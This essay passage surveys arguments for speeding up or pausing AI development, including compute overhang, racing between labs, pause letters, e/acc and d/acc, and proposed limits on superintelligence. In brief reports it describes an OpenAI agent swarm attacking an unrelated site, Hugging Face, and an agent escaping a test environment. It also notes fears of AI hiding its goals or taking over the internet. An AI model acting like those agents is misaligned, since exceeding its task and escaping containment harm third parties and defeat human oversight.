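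In this reasoning, the danger to escape is a worse AI that somebody else builds, not nanotechnology, plague or nuclear war. The older argument, which was about those other dangers, had meanwhile almost disappeared from discussion. Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy still defended it in 2015, arguing that speeding up advanced AI could easily reduce humanity's exposure to the most extreme catastrophes. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) of the research group AI Impacts collected the reasons people gave for not slowing AI down. She included this argument but said in a note that she hadn't heard it recently.

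People at AI companies had two other reasons for building AI soon. One was about how much computing power would exist when AI arrived, and the other about who would build it.

### Build it while computers are scarce

In 2023, three months after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, on how it meant to handle artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI wrote that many people at the company thought the safest future combined "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds", meaning that AGI would come soon and its much more powerful successors would follow slowly. One reason was that an early start would leave less unused computing power, or "compute overhang". Readers picked out this passage in a LessWrong discussion, *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*.

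Suppose nobody works on AGI for ten years, while the price of computing halves every two years. When work resumes, the same money buys 32 times as much computing. A program that would once have filled a data centre might run on a small cluster, or even, as one LessWrong reader suggested, on a laptop. The first AGI could then run in many more copies, and it might improve itself before anyone had studied its weaker versions. If AGI arrives while computing is still scarce, its developers have to build new data centres for each large improvement, which takes time and is visible to other people.

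The overhang argument doesn't need the danger premise or the rescue premise, since it would work just as well in a world without germs or bombs. It keeps the value premise and the part of the order premise about developers being able to bring AI forward. It strengthens the arrival premise, because waiting now makes the arrival more dangerous. Bostrom had also worried about overhang, but he concluded in 2014 that faster hardware was probably harmful.

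Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog many AI safety researchers read, explained the reasoning at more length in the Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023). The post's argument is that people could probably cope with an AI somewhat cleverer than themselves and learn a great deal from it, so they should want as much time as possible between that AI and one they could not cope with. Doing research now leaves less time before the first of these AIs, but it lengthens the period between the two because it uses up the easy software improvements, and computing power then limits later progress.

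Whether the exchange is a good one depends on the price. If haste costs x early years and gains y late ones, and a late year of safety research is worth k early years, haste pays when

k × y > x.

Alexander noted that Metaculus, a forecasting website, had moved its date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, though he suspected that the change was too large. If all twelve years were lost, and a late year is worth five early ones, the dangerous final stretch would have to last 2.4 years longer than it otherwise would to make up for that loss.

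Alexander doubted that late years were worth so much more to safety research. The safety researchers he had talked to already had plenty of work to do on existing models and wanted to understand them before the next ones came out. One told him that the arguments for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on.

OpenAI also argued that releasing gradually stronger systems would give people time to adapt. Alexander replied that a company that believed this would release one system, then wait until researchers and the public had caught up before releasing another. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February, and was expected to announce GPT-4 within months.

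### The spending on chips

In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was trying to raise trillions of dollars to expand chip manufacturing. A LessWrong reader asked why someone worried about an overhang, or surplus of computing power, would want more chips, and suspected that the overhang argument was a justification for something Altman wanted to do anyway. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. By that November Altman put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years.

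One partial defence of the spending is that a company that uses every chip as it arrives builds up no stockpile, so AI improves steadily as the supply of chips grows. But the chips that train an AI can also run it. Once a company has an AI that can do research, it can use a large share of its existing chips to run copies of it. The speed of the final stage therefore depends on how many chips exist, whether or not they were idle beforehand. Alexander's version of the argument also relied on computing power growing slowly and conspicuously. Spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres is conspicuous, but it makes computing power grow quickly.

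Another reader doubted that an early arrival of AGI would have meant a small overhang, because companies in 2023 could still increase their spending enormously. Altman said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, and two years later the Stargate budget was $500 billion, although that covers years of construction rather than one training run. If someone had discovered how to build AGI in 2023, developers would have had a lot of room to scale it up quickly. On this view, overhang is smallest when developers are already spending nearly all they can.

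The argument could still be right about a long halt in research during which chips keep getting cheaper. But it is a poor account of what OpenAI did, because the company both shortened the wait and increased the supply of chips.

### Careful builders first

In his email to Musk, Altman made the other argument in its simplest form, which is that somebody will build powerful AI whatever anyone does, so the people who take the danger seriously should build it before those who don't. MIRI's early plan to build a Friendly AI first was based on a version of this argument.

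All five premises still apply here, but their content changes. The danger premise now refers to careless or hostile developers, whose yearly chance of launching an unsafe AI is the ρ in the account of MIRI above. The rescue premise is that a careful group's AI would defend people against careless developers' AI, or that its lead would let the group set standards for everyone. Waiting does not help, because rivals will not wait. The order premise becomes much more demanding, because it now requires one company to develop AI before the others, rather than AI merely arriving before nanotechnology.

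OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) gives two reasons for building such a dangerous technology. OpenAI expected superintelligence to lead to a much better world, and it thought that stopping development would be risky and difficult because the cost of building it falls every year and the number of builders keeps growing. A ban might require something like worldwide surveillance and could still fail. Kurzweil had made much the same argument to Joy.

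Dario Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic's "Race to the Top" means showing that responsible practices are possible and making rivals want to copy them, rather than rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies soon become more interested in those practices. He thinks this strategy would work to some extent for a company in second place and better for the leader, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

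That concession can be put into numbers. Suppose that without the careful company, somebody else builds the AI with a risk of b. If the careful company joins in, it has a chance q of finishing first with a lower risk, c, but the extra competition raises everyone's risk by d. The total risk is then

b - q(b - c) + d,

so the company makes the world safer only if q(b - c) is greater than d. With an invented 30% for b, 20% for c and a one-in-three chance of winning, the benefit is about 3.3 percentage points. If a year of alignment research lowers the risk by one point, as McAleese guessed, the company does more harm than good once it brings AI forward by more than about three years. Safety methods that its rivals adopt would count in its favour, and Amodei's case depends mainly on those.

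The record up to 2023 suggests that d was not small. Alexander recalled that people worried about AI in the early 2010s had hoped to avoid a race by leaving DeepMind to go slowly and get everything right, and that the founding of OpenAI ended that hope. OpenAI's leads were also brief. Several other companies had models comparable to its best-known language and image models within a few months. Anthropic then became another competitor. The reasoning that justified starting OpenAI because of Google could equally justify starting Anthropic because of OpenAI, and it gives the next group no reason to stay out.

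In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another safety-conscious project and start assisting it if that project comes close to building AGI first. The charter's example of a typical trigger is a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Alexander called this promise a great start but asked who would judge the odds and who would decide which projects were safety-conscious.

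A lead also gives careful developers time to pause. If they are two years ahead, Alexander explained, they can stop for two years without anyone overtaking them, and they should save that pause for just before AI becomes dangerous, when there is most to learn. He thought the plan needed too much to go right. Companies that had raced for a decade would have to become "model citizens" just when their products were worth most.

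### Alexander's reasons and Grace's reply

Alexander was also unenthusiastic about slowing down. In an August 2022 post he gave three reasons against it, which Grace summarised that December. Pressure from safety advocates would mostly slow the United States and the most careful companies, letting others take the lead. A worldwide agreement looked extremely hard to reach. And campaigning against AI companies would turn their staff, many of them friends of the safety researchers, into opponents.

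Grace thought people had dismissed the idea before examining it. She wrote that for years, some of those most afraid of AI had been willing to try designing a godlike, perfectly good machine, yet thought it hopelessly ambitious to persuade people not to build a dangerous one. She pointed to valuable technologies that people had held back out of caution, including human cloning, nuclear energy and many kinds of medical research. American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year.

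Few of her examples offer a country as much power as AI might, and states did build nuclear weapons. But Sandberg's review of past bans, discussed above, found that they worked best on technologies that needed large, visible facilities. The most advanced AI now needs some of the largest facilities on Earth, so it may be easier to restrain today than after chips have been getting cheaper for another decade.

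Grace used simple games to test whether AI is really an arms race. Two players each decide whether to build, and a player who builds gives up one unit. If only one builds, that player takes the other's ten units. If neither builds, both get zero. Grace then added a chance that building destroys everything, in which case both players lose ten units. The table gives one player's average result for three levels of that chance. The middle row is Grace's example, and the others follow from her rules.

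| Chance of disaster if anyone builds | Build alone | Both build | Wait while the rival builds | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +7 | -2 | -10 | Always build |
| 50% | -1 | -6 | -10 | Do what the rival does |
| 95% | -10 | -10.5 | -10 | Never build |

If the chance of disaster is below 45%, racing is the best choice whatever the rival does. Between 45% and 90%, each player wants to wait if the other will, so the problem is trust and communication. Above 90%, a player should stay out even if the rival is certain to build.

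Grace stressed that the numbers were made up, but one of them strongly affects the result. Losing to the rival counts as a loss of ten units, the same as the destruction of everything, and someone who holds the value premise could not accept that. If a rival's safe AI would still leave humanity with most of its future, racing stops making sense at a much lower level of danger.

In a more detailed model, Grace found, surprisingly, that a player does best by giving up the race and working only on safety, even when the rival puts everything into speed. The model assumes that an unaligned AI has a 7% chance of killing everyone and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival is a little more likely than the player to misuse a victory, and gets half the benefit of the player's safety work. Racing would give the player an even chance of winning, but with no safety work done. Working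 only on safety gets the rival halfway to full safety, which is a better outcome in the model.

Grace answered Alexander's third reason more bluntly. She argued that researchers have no moral right to endanger the world, so asking them to be careful does not betray them. Many already agreed that the danger was real, and the median researcher in one survey put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5 to 10%. She added that people outside the safety community could ask them instead. But she thought the arguments that speed makes AI safer, by keeping progress smooth or by saving the slowdown for later, could go either way.

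### From six months to a prohibition

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signers included Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The letter quoted OpenAI's statement that developers might "at some point" need independent review before training new systems, and argued that this point had come. The leading companies did not pause, and in July Musk announced his own AI company.

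Some critics said that a pause would create an overhang. The effect of a six-month pause would be modest. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same money buys about 19% more computing after six months. Even if the total supply of AI chips grew fourfold each year, it would only double in that time. The objection is stronger against a ten-year pause, but so is the argument that researchers would learn something useful during it.

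That autumn Alexander surveyed a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Pause for Thought*. Some participants wanted a pause at once, others wanted to save it for when it would most help safety research, and a few wanted to stop altogether until the safety problem was solved. Nora Belrose of EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, opposed any pause, partly because safety researchers learn by working with advanced systems.

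Alexander added his own worry, which revived the original argument that AI could help humanity escape other dangers. He put the chance that AI would destroy the world at about 20%. But if nobody ever built it, he thought there was at least a 50% chance that within a century humanity would either be dead, most likely from synthetic biology, or be sinking into poverty and misrule. He still favoured short, well-designed pauses, because they might make AI much safer with few drawbacks.

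Alexander's figures support that distinction. A 50% chance of disaster from other dangers over a century is a risk of about 0.69% a year. A five-year pause would then be worthwhile if it reduced the AI risk from 20% to about 17%. A pause of more than 32 years would increase the overall risk even if it made AI perfectly safe, because the accumulated risk from other dangers would exceed the original 20%. With Ord's much lower estimates, the limit is about 250 years. Alexander's rate probably overstates the risk added by a short pause, since he expected these troubles to take generations to become critical, and a poor and badly governed world might eventually recover.

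In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much shorter statement, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. It would last until there was broad scientific consensus that people could develop superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The signers included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible. Unlike the 2023 letter, the statement sets conditions instead of a date, so nobody can say in advance how much background risk the wait would add. But it leaves people free to use less powerful AI against disease and other threats, which partly answers Alexander's worry.

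### Amodei before and after the summer of 2026

In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, on the dangers of what he called a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was unrealistic because other companies, and then authoritarian states, would carry on. The only way he saw to slow down was for democracies to deny chips to authoritarian governments, then use some of the resulting lead to build more carefully.

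The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), called this accelerationism and said he found it abhorrent. He made the same complaint about Bostrom's paper on timing. He credited Amodei with unusual openness about the risks. But Amodei had dismissed a central argument for expecting disaster, that an AI with almost any goal will have reasons to seek power. He said that people who don't build AI systems every day misjudge how often neat theories fail. Häggström answered that if Amodei had learned from his laboratory work why this theory fails, he should explain it. Häggström also thought that nobody should launch a superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's people. He took the last line of Amodei's essay, "We have no time to lose", as a sign that Amodei might launch one without asking.

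The phrase "full speed ahead" is unfair to an essay that looked for ways to gain time. Häggström was right on the theoretical point that experience with today's systems is little guide to a system clever enough to hide its goals. He also noted that some of Anthropic's own research suggested models were becoming aware of their situation.

By September Amodei had changed his mind, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a model-sharing site unrelated to their task. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits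 on speed, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to bringing in outside evaluators.

He still thought the 2023 proposal had "made little sense back then", because the models of that time could barely act in the world or deceive anyone. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. In the notation used here, he thought a(T) was almost flat in 2023 and had since become steep. If two more years would now cut the risk from 20% to 10% (invented figures), humanity's chance of surviving would rise from 80% to almost 90% with Ord's background risk, and to nearly 89% even with Alexander's.

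Amodei's account of 2023 is less convincing. The researchers Alexander interviewed that year had more to study than they could manage, and governments could have used a pause to write laws and train inspectors. Amodei also ran one of the companies that would have had to pause.

The media scholar Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race was likely to lead to the worst outcomes but objected to letting Amodei direct the slowdown. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit that holds every company in place benefits the leader, which is a reason to have governments set the limit but doesn't justify going without one.

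### A limit on how clever AI may be

OpenAI was moving in the same direction, but unevenly. In September 2026, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* described a debate inside the company over how far and how fast the race could safely go. That month OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a closed test environment. Yet OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published the same month, lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals, partly to help with alignment. An automated researcher is also the most likely cause of the sudden acceleration that OpenAI had hoped to avoid in 2023. AI has already begun to do more of the work of building new AI, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026), which also proposes a way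 to measure AI's share of research and development.

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they still called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

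*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the post as saying that, even if an AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom had all hoped for rescue by a machine far more intelligent than people. If AI must stay within reach of human understanding, people can have a powerful assistant against plagues and wars, but they have to give up the all-powerful guardian, or at least wait much longer for it.

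Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, an idea that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward the week before. A language model reads a text and gives a probability to each possible next word. If the words that actually come next had probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the model's loss is

L = -(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ... + ln pₙ),

and its perplexity is exp(L). A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four words. Better models have lower scores.

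Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures, offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures, and agreed that companies must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight. But he thought loss alone made a poor limit. Loss describes a model after the first stage of training, when it has only learned to predict text. It misses what the model gains in the next stage, reinforcement learning, when developers reward it for solving problems and writing working code. Companies could also game the measure, and a limit on loss would push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

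The overhang argument applies to this kind of limit too. If companies stop at an agreed score but keep building data centres, they will accumulate computing power they are not allowed to use for a better model. When the limit is raised, or someone breaks it, several years' worth of chips will be ready at once. Raising the limit in small steps or agreeing to buy fewer chips would reduce that danger.

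## Effective accelerationism, 2022–2026

A few people on Twitter began to argue that nobody should slow AI down, while AI companies and safety researchers were debating pauses. In May 2022, four of them published a newsletter under pseudonyms that contains the earliest known mention of effective accelerationism, or e/acc. They adapted the name from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good and counts AI among the greatest dangers. In December 2023, *Forbes* revealed that the best known of the four, "Beff Jezos", was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google before founding Extropic, which designs hardware for AI.

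The extropians had wanted AI in time to prevent a war, whereas Verdon wanted it because he thought life depends on growth and a civilisation that stops growing will die.

### From heat to markets

Verdon's newsletter published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* in July 2022. It sets out the movement's reasoning in short points, which come to roughly this:

1. Matter with a steady supply of energy tends to arrange itself so that it captures more energy and turns it into heat. Life began in this way.
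2. Things that copy themselves use energy faster, so nature favours them. Evolution is a special case of the same tendency.
3. Intelligence helps living things find resources, so nature favours intelligence too.
4. Companies and states are larger organisms made of people. Markets move resources to the ones that are useful to civilisation, which makes capitalism a form of intelligence.
5. Central control cannot do this job.
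6. People should therefore let markets find uses for each new technology, and should help the whole process go faster.

The Notes give several reasons for the fifth step. Planners rely on models simple enough for a person to follow, but society is chaotic, so small errors grow. Information gets lost on its way up a hierarchy, and a corrupt person at the top can damage everything below. Planners also reduce variety to make their task easier. On this point the Notes cite the statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem that natural selection raises a population's average fitness at a rate proportional to how much its members differ in fitness.

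Suppose two companies of equal size grow by 0% and 10% a year. Their average growth is 5%. A year later the faster company is larger, so average growth has risen to about 5.2%, although neither company's growth rate has changed. If both had grown by 5%, the average would have stayed at 5%.

This is a good reason to let many companies try many things, but selection improves a population only if some members survive the others' failures. When a company goes bankrupt, others take over its customers. If a thousand experiments each carry a 0.1% risk of ending civilisation, civilisation has about a 37% chance of surviving them all, however beneficial the successful ones are.

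### What the physics supports

The first step borrows from a real result about heat. If a process gives off heat Q to surroundings at temperature T, then

P(forward) / P(reverse) = exp(Q / kT),

where k is a physical constant. A process that gives off ten times kT is about 22,000 times as likely as the same process running backwards. A bouncing ball, for example, comes to rest and slightly warms the floor, but a warm floor never sets a resting ball bouncing. The physicist Jeremy England has used results of this kind to suggest how matter might organise itself into something like life.

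The Notes go further and claim that the universe exponentially favours futures in which matter captures more energy and converts it into entropy (roughly, disorder). But the formula compares a process with its own reverse. For two different processes, A and B, that start from the same point, it gives

P(A) / P(B) = exp((Q_A - Q_B) / kT) × P(A reversed) / P(B reversed),

and the last ratio can outweigh the difference in heat. Petrol gives off far more heat by burning than by standing in a can, yet it may stand there for years if nobody lights it. So the formula cannot tell anyone that civilisation will grow, let alone that it will grow faster without regulation.

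Even if nature did favour growth, that would not make growth good. Grey goo would capture energy and replicate extremely well, so it would be a great success by the standard of the first two steps. The Notes urge people to follow the "will of the universe". One reader imagined a doctor who uses the same phrase to explain why he won't treat a woman's cancer, and who adds that her body will provide nutrients for younger living things.

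It is also unclear why a natural tendency should need a movement to help it. Verdon answers that expectations are partly self-fulfilling, because people who expect a worse future build less and so make it worse. That is plausible, but it is a claim about psychology and does not depend on the thermodynamics being right.

### Grow or die

The Notes first mention danger near the end, where they claim that trying to keep humanity in its present state, in a "static equilibrium", is "a recipe for catastrophic failure". They do not name the catastrophe or say when it might come.

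In a December 2023 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, published as *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, Verdon said he felt a responsibility to expand civilisation in order to preserve it, "because the options are to grow or die". He did not think slowing down was "actually an option", and he argued that people cooperate more when an economy is growing than when they have to divide a shrinking one. The following February, in *Why e/acc Is Right with Beff Jezos (Guillaume Verdon)*, Adams and Hoffman (2024) summarised him as believing that people who fear AI are taking humanity in the worst possible direction.

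Trammell and Aschenbrenner make a more careful case that stopping for good is fatal, but slowing down is very different. On Ord's estimates, a ten-year pause would reduce humanity's prospects by less than 1%. Verdon described only two paths, joining the acceleration or going back to the forest without technology. When Fridman asked about a middle ground, Verdon replied that the market would supply the caution, because companies and customers don't put money into things that harm them.

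Verdon called the concentration of AI in very few hands "one of the biggest existential risks", especially if large companies and the government held it together. He said they might even persuade the public that AI had never existed. He pointed out that history offers plenty of evidence of what people do with too much power, whereas he thought fears of AI itself came from films such as *The Terminator*. He wanted a "separation of AI and state", with freely available AI models never far behind the best private ones.

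Yudkowsky in 2000, Goertzel with his AI Nanny and the researchers at MIRI all hoped that one powerful AI would protect everybody. Verdon, by contrast, thinks a single AI in control of the world would itself be the disaster. His worry is a serious objection to their plans, and some of them shared it. But spreading powerful AI widely makes it more likely that one of its owners will be careless or malicious, which was Yudkowsky's reason in 2001 for preferring ten AI projects to a hundred.

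### Why there are no probabilities

Asked for his p(doom), Verdon said he didn't have one. He argued that the future is chaotic, so small uncertainties now become large ones later, and that anyone who could predict it well enough to give such a number would be rich from trading shares. He also argued that evolution has made people imagine frightening futures more readily than good ones.

These doubts about precise figures are reasonable, but they apply equally to predictions of good outcomes. In the same interview, Verdon said that the laws of physics make the future statistically "better and grander", and that he considered tyranny much more likely than a disaster caused by AI. Both are claims about probability, but he gave no numbers, which makes them harder to check. Yudkowsky's 1999 estimates were badly wrong, but readers could see this because he had given a date and a percentage.

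Verdon expected markets to make AI safe. He argued that people run the AI systems that are useful to them and drop the others, much as their ancestors bred wolves into dogs. He agreed that anyone who deploys an AI should be liable for the harm it does, and he expected independent auditors to appear because customers would want proof of reliability. He rejected a proposal that companies spend a third of their research budgets on safety, calling the figure arbitrary. He also doubted that AI would improve itself suddenly, expecting steady exponential growth instead.

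Liability works well for a faulty car or a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but it cannot deter a disaster that leaves nobody to sue. A company that could pay at most $100 billion in damages has no more financial reason to prevent the end of the world than to prevent a $100 billion accident. The comparison with dogs also assumes that people remain the breeders. Fridman mentioned the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection will favour AIs over humans. Verdon answered that humans and AI together make a powerful combination, and that it wasn't clear AI alone would win. Yet according to the Notes, nature statistically favours higher forms of intelligence, which seems to support Hendrycks.

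### Andreessen's manifesto

In October 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz backs many technology companies, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023). Like the Notes, it treats markets as a form of intelligence and says societies must grow or die, but it contains no thermodynamics. Andreessen argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and that technology is the only source left because populations are shrinking and resources are limited. He expects that without growth, people will fight over what there is until society decays and collapses.

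He describes AI as a "universal problem solver" that could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire. He concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that preventing an AI that would have saved people is "a form of murder". In reply, Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and asked about the lives that AI might end.

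About 62 million people die each year. If AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean about six million more deaths. But if the delay also made AI 0.1 percentage points less likely to kill everyone, it would save eight million lives on average. Andreessen counts only the deaths from delay. By his reasoning, a regulator who holds back an untested drug is a murderer if the drug works, but gets no credit for the lives saved if it is poisonous.

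Andreessen mentions existential risk once, as the first item in a list of names for what he calls a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology. The list also includes sustainability, tech ethics and risk management. He says the campaign has lasted six decades and draws on ideas derived from communism. He doesn't reply to any argument that AI might be dangerous, but he says more technology can solve every material problem, including those that technology creates. He gives vaccines as the solution to pandemics, but vaccines ended some terrible diseases only because enough people had survived long enough to invent them.

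The table compares these two versions with the plan that Yudkowsky wrote in 2000.

| Premise | Yudkowsky in 2000 | Verdon | Andreessen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | War fought with nanotechnology, probably before 2015 | A civilisation that stops growing, or AI in too few hands | Stagnation, and deaths that AI could prevent |
| Rescue | One mind powerful enough to prevent catastrophe | Growth, with many competing AIs | Technology in general, above all AI |
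| Arrival | AI may well be deadly, but waiting would not help | Markets will select safe AI | Fear of AI is part of a campaign against technology |
| Order | A few programmers can bring AI forward | Optimism that spreads online can speed up growth | Investors and builders can, if governments let them |
| Value | The survival of intelligent life | The growth of intelligence, in any material | More people, living in abundance |

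Yudkowsky could justify speeding up AI only if other technologies were very dangerous, because he thought AI was about as likely as not to kill everyone. Verdon and Andreessen treat the danger from AI as negligible, so even a tiny risk from other sources is enough to justify speed. Their case therefore depends on AI being safe rather than on stagnation being deadly, but they argue for AI's safety less than for any of their other claims.

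### If AI replaced people

Andreessen wants the human population to reach at least 50 billion, on Earth and beyond, with machines that work for people. The Notes state that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biological life and that intelligence must move to other materials to reach the stars. Some members, including Verdon, call themselves post-humanists.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied in December 2023 that Verdon supported actions that Verdon himself expected to end in human extinction, and thought this would be good. Yudkowsky wondered what he and Verdon could debate, since they seemed to agree about what would happen and disagree only about whether it was terrible. Mowshowitz added that, according to surveys, perhaps 15% of the people who used the e/acc label accepted human extinction. He thought most of the others had joined for more reasonable causes,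 and objected to their habit of calling opponents "decels" (short for decelerationists). He wrote that most people who worried about AI strongly favoured nuclear power and nearly every other technology.

Some of Mowshowitz's readers thought he had misjudged Verdon, who values consciousness and would regard a world with less of it as worse. Verdon was also milder in the Fridman interview than in the Notes. He thought the most likely future was that people would improve themselves with AI and live alongside entirely non-biological AIs. He spoke of a duty to the many more humans a bigger civilisation could support.

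The case for haste depends heavily on whether the AIs that might replace people would be conscious. The Notes dismiss the worry about "zombie" AIs, which would be intelligent but feel nothing, arguing that conscious AIs would outcompete them in evolution. This assumption can reverse the result of the first section's example, in which AI carried a 20% risk that fell by one percentage point with each year of safety work, background risk was 0.2% a year, and waiting was clearly better. If a conscious AI civilisation replaced humanity in nine out of ten of the bad cases, and this were just as good as humanity surviving, the risk of losing everything of value would fall to 2%, and a year of safety work would reduce it by only 0.1 points. That is less than the background risk, so haste would be better.

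Nobody has good evidence for nine out of ten or any other figure. One of Mowshowitz's readers suggested that consciousness may have been the easiest way for evolution to make animals clever, but engineers often reach the same result differently, as they did with aircraft that fly without feathers. If the first powerful AI might feel nothing, someone who wants to fill the universe with consciousness has a strong reason to find out whether it would before building it. Bostrom's 2003 argument for putting safety ahead of speed applies to this goal too.

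### Buterin's defensive acceleration

In November 2023 Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published the essay *My techno-optimism*. He agreed with the accelerationists that delaying technology usually does great harm, but he thought AI was fundamentally different from other inventions and deserved unusual care. He proposed "d/acc", in which the d can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. It means speeding up technologies that protect people, much as Bostrom had recommended in 2002, and preferring those that do not need a central authority.

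In a passage that Unchained quotes, Buterin complained that both sides had too many plans for saving the world that would give a small group "extreme and opaque power". Verdon would agree with him about governments and AI monopolies. But Buterin's complaint also covers a company that races to build a superintelligence, even with the best intentions, because it would gain the same kind of power.

A one-day d/acc summit in November 2024, introduced in *The d/acc Vision* (Buterin, 2024), covered subjects including defence against disease, computer security, longer lives, decentralised AI and better ways for the public to work out what is true. By then people were also trying to start companies based on the idea. In its interview with Buterin, 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, mentioned a start-up programme for founders who wanted to build defensive technology.

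Verdon called d/acc a "fork" of e/acc, the programmers' term for a new version of existing software, but d/acc's successes would weaken the case for speeding up AI. If defences such as the air filters and germ detectors that Ord favoured removed two-thirds of the danger he expects from engineered pandemics, the total risk from sources other than AI would fall from about 0.09% to 0.07% a year.

People who disagreed about most other things liked the essay. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen wrote that it brought together many ideas that people usually see as conflicting. Mowshowitz considered it a promising way forward.

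One reader, however, found a weakness in Buterin's optimistic view of defence, which held that when one generation of technology causes a problem, the next usually fixes it, as happened with smog, acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer. The reader pointed out that people had years to work on those problems, while a superintelligence might allow no second attempt. Filters and vaccines would help against an AI-designed germ, but they would not stop an AI that took control some other way. Buterin's demand for special care with AI partly answers this, because defence can give safety researchers more time but cannot replace their work.

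### One family or two?

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres group most of the people in this history under the label TESCREAL. The letters stand for transhumanism (using technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind), extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (a philosophy of expansion into space), rationalism (the community around LessWrong), effective altruism and longtermism (the view that protecting the far future is a leading moral priority). Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, ideas and roots in eugenics, and that together they drive the race to build human-level AI. Torres describes e/acc as an extension of TESCREAL. Unchained similarly calls e/acc and its critics branches of one Silicon Valley ideology.

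Strong evidence links the older movements. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Goertzel debated on the same mailing list, Yudkowsky's institute employed Goertzel, and the LessWrong community grew out of Yudkowsky's blog posts. The closest documented influences on e/acc are other people.

A footnote in the Notes credits the British philosopher Nick Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, and calls one of his works the founding text of accelerationism. Land, a leading member of the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, described capitalism as an independent force that is remaking society, and wrote at length about humanity disintegrating as AI improves. Andreessen took the phrase "techno-capital machine" from him and listed him among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism. Verdon also speaks of "techno-capital", and his word for beliefs that make themselves true, "hyperstition", comes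 from Land's circle. Land has expressed support for e/acc, but the effective accelerationists were far more cheerful than he was. Andreessen insists that the machine works for people, whereas Land did not promise that the process would be good for anyone.

Andreessen also says accelerationists should ensure that Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns continues to hold. This is a documented link to the older movements, although Kurzweil thought hardly anything could disturb the trend. Effective altruism influenced e/acc mostly as something to oppose. Verdon said he wanted a movement to counter the view that was taking over Silicon Valley, and the Notes contrast e/acc with the effective altruists who oppose human-level AI.

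Other similarities may be coincidental. The name "Extropic" recalls the extropians, who chose their own name to suggest the opposite of entropy, so Verdon may well have known of them. Moravec argued in 1988 that only a fast-growing culture could hope to outlast every accident, which is very close to "grow or die". Yudkowsky's plan of 2000 counted only the destruction of all intelligent life as failure, so he too had once been willing to accept human extinction if other intelligent life survived. But neither the Notes nor Andreessen's manifesto cites Moravec, Yudkowsky's plan, or Bostrom's case for getting superintelligence before nanotechnology. People who want rapid growth and distrust governments could have reached the same conclusions on their own.

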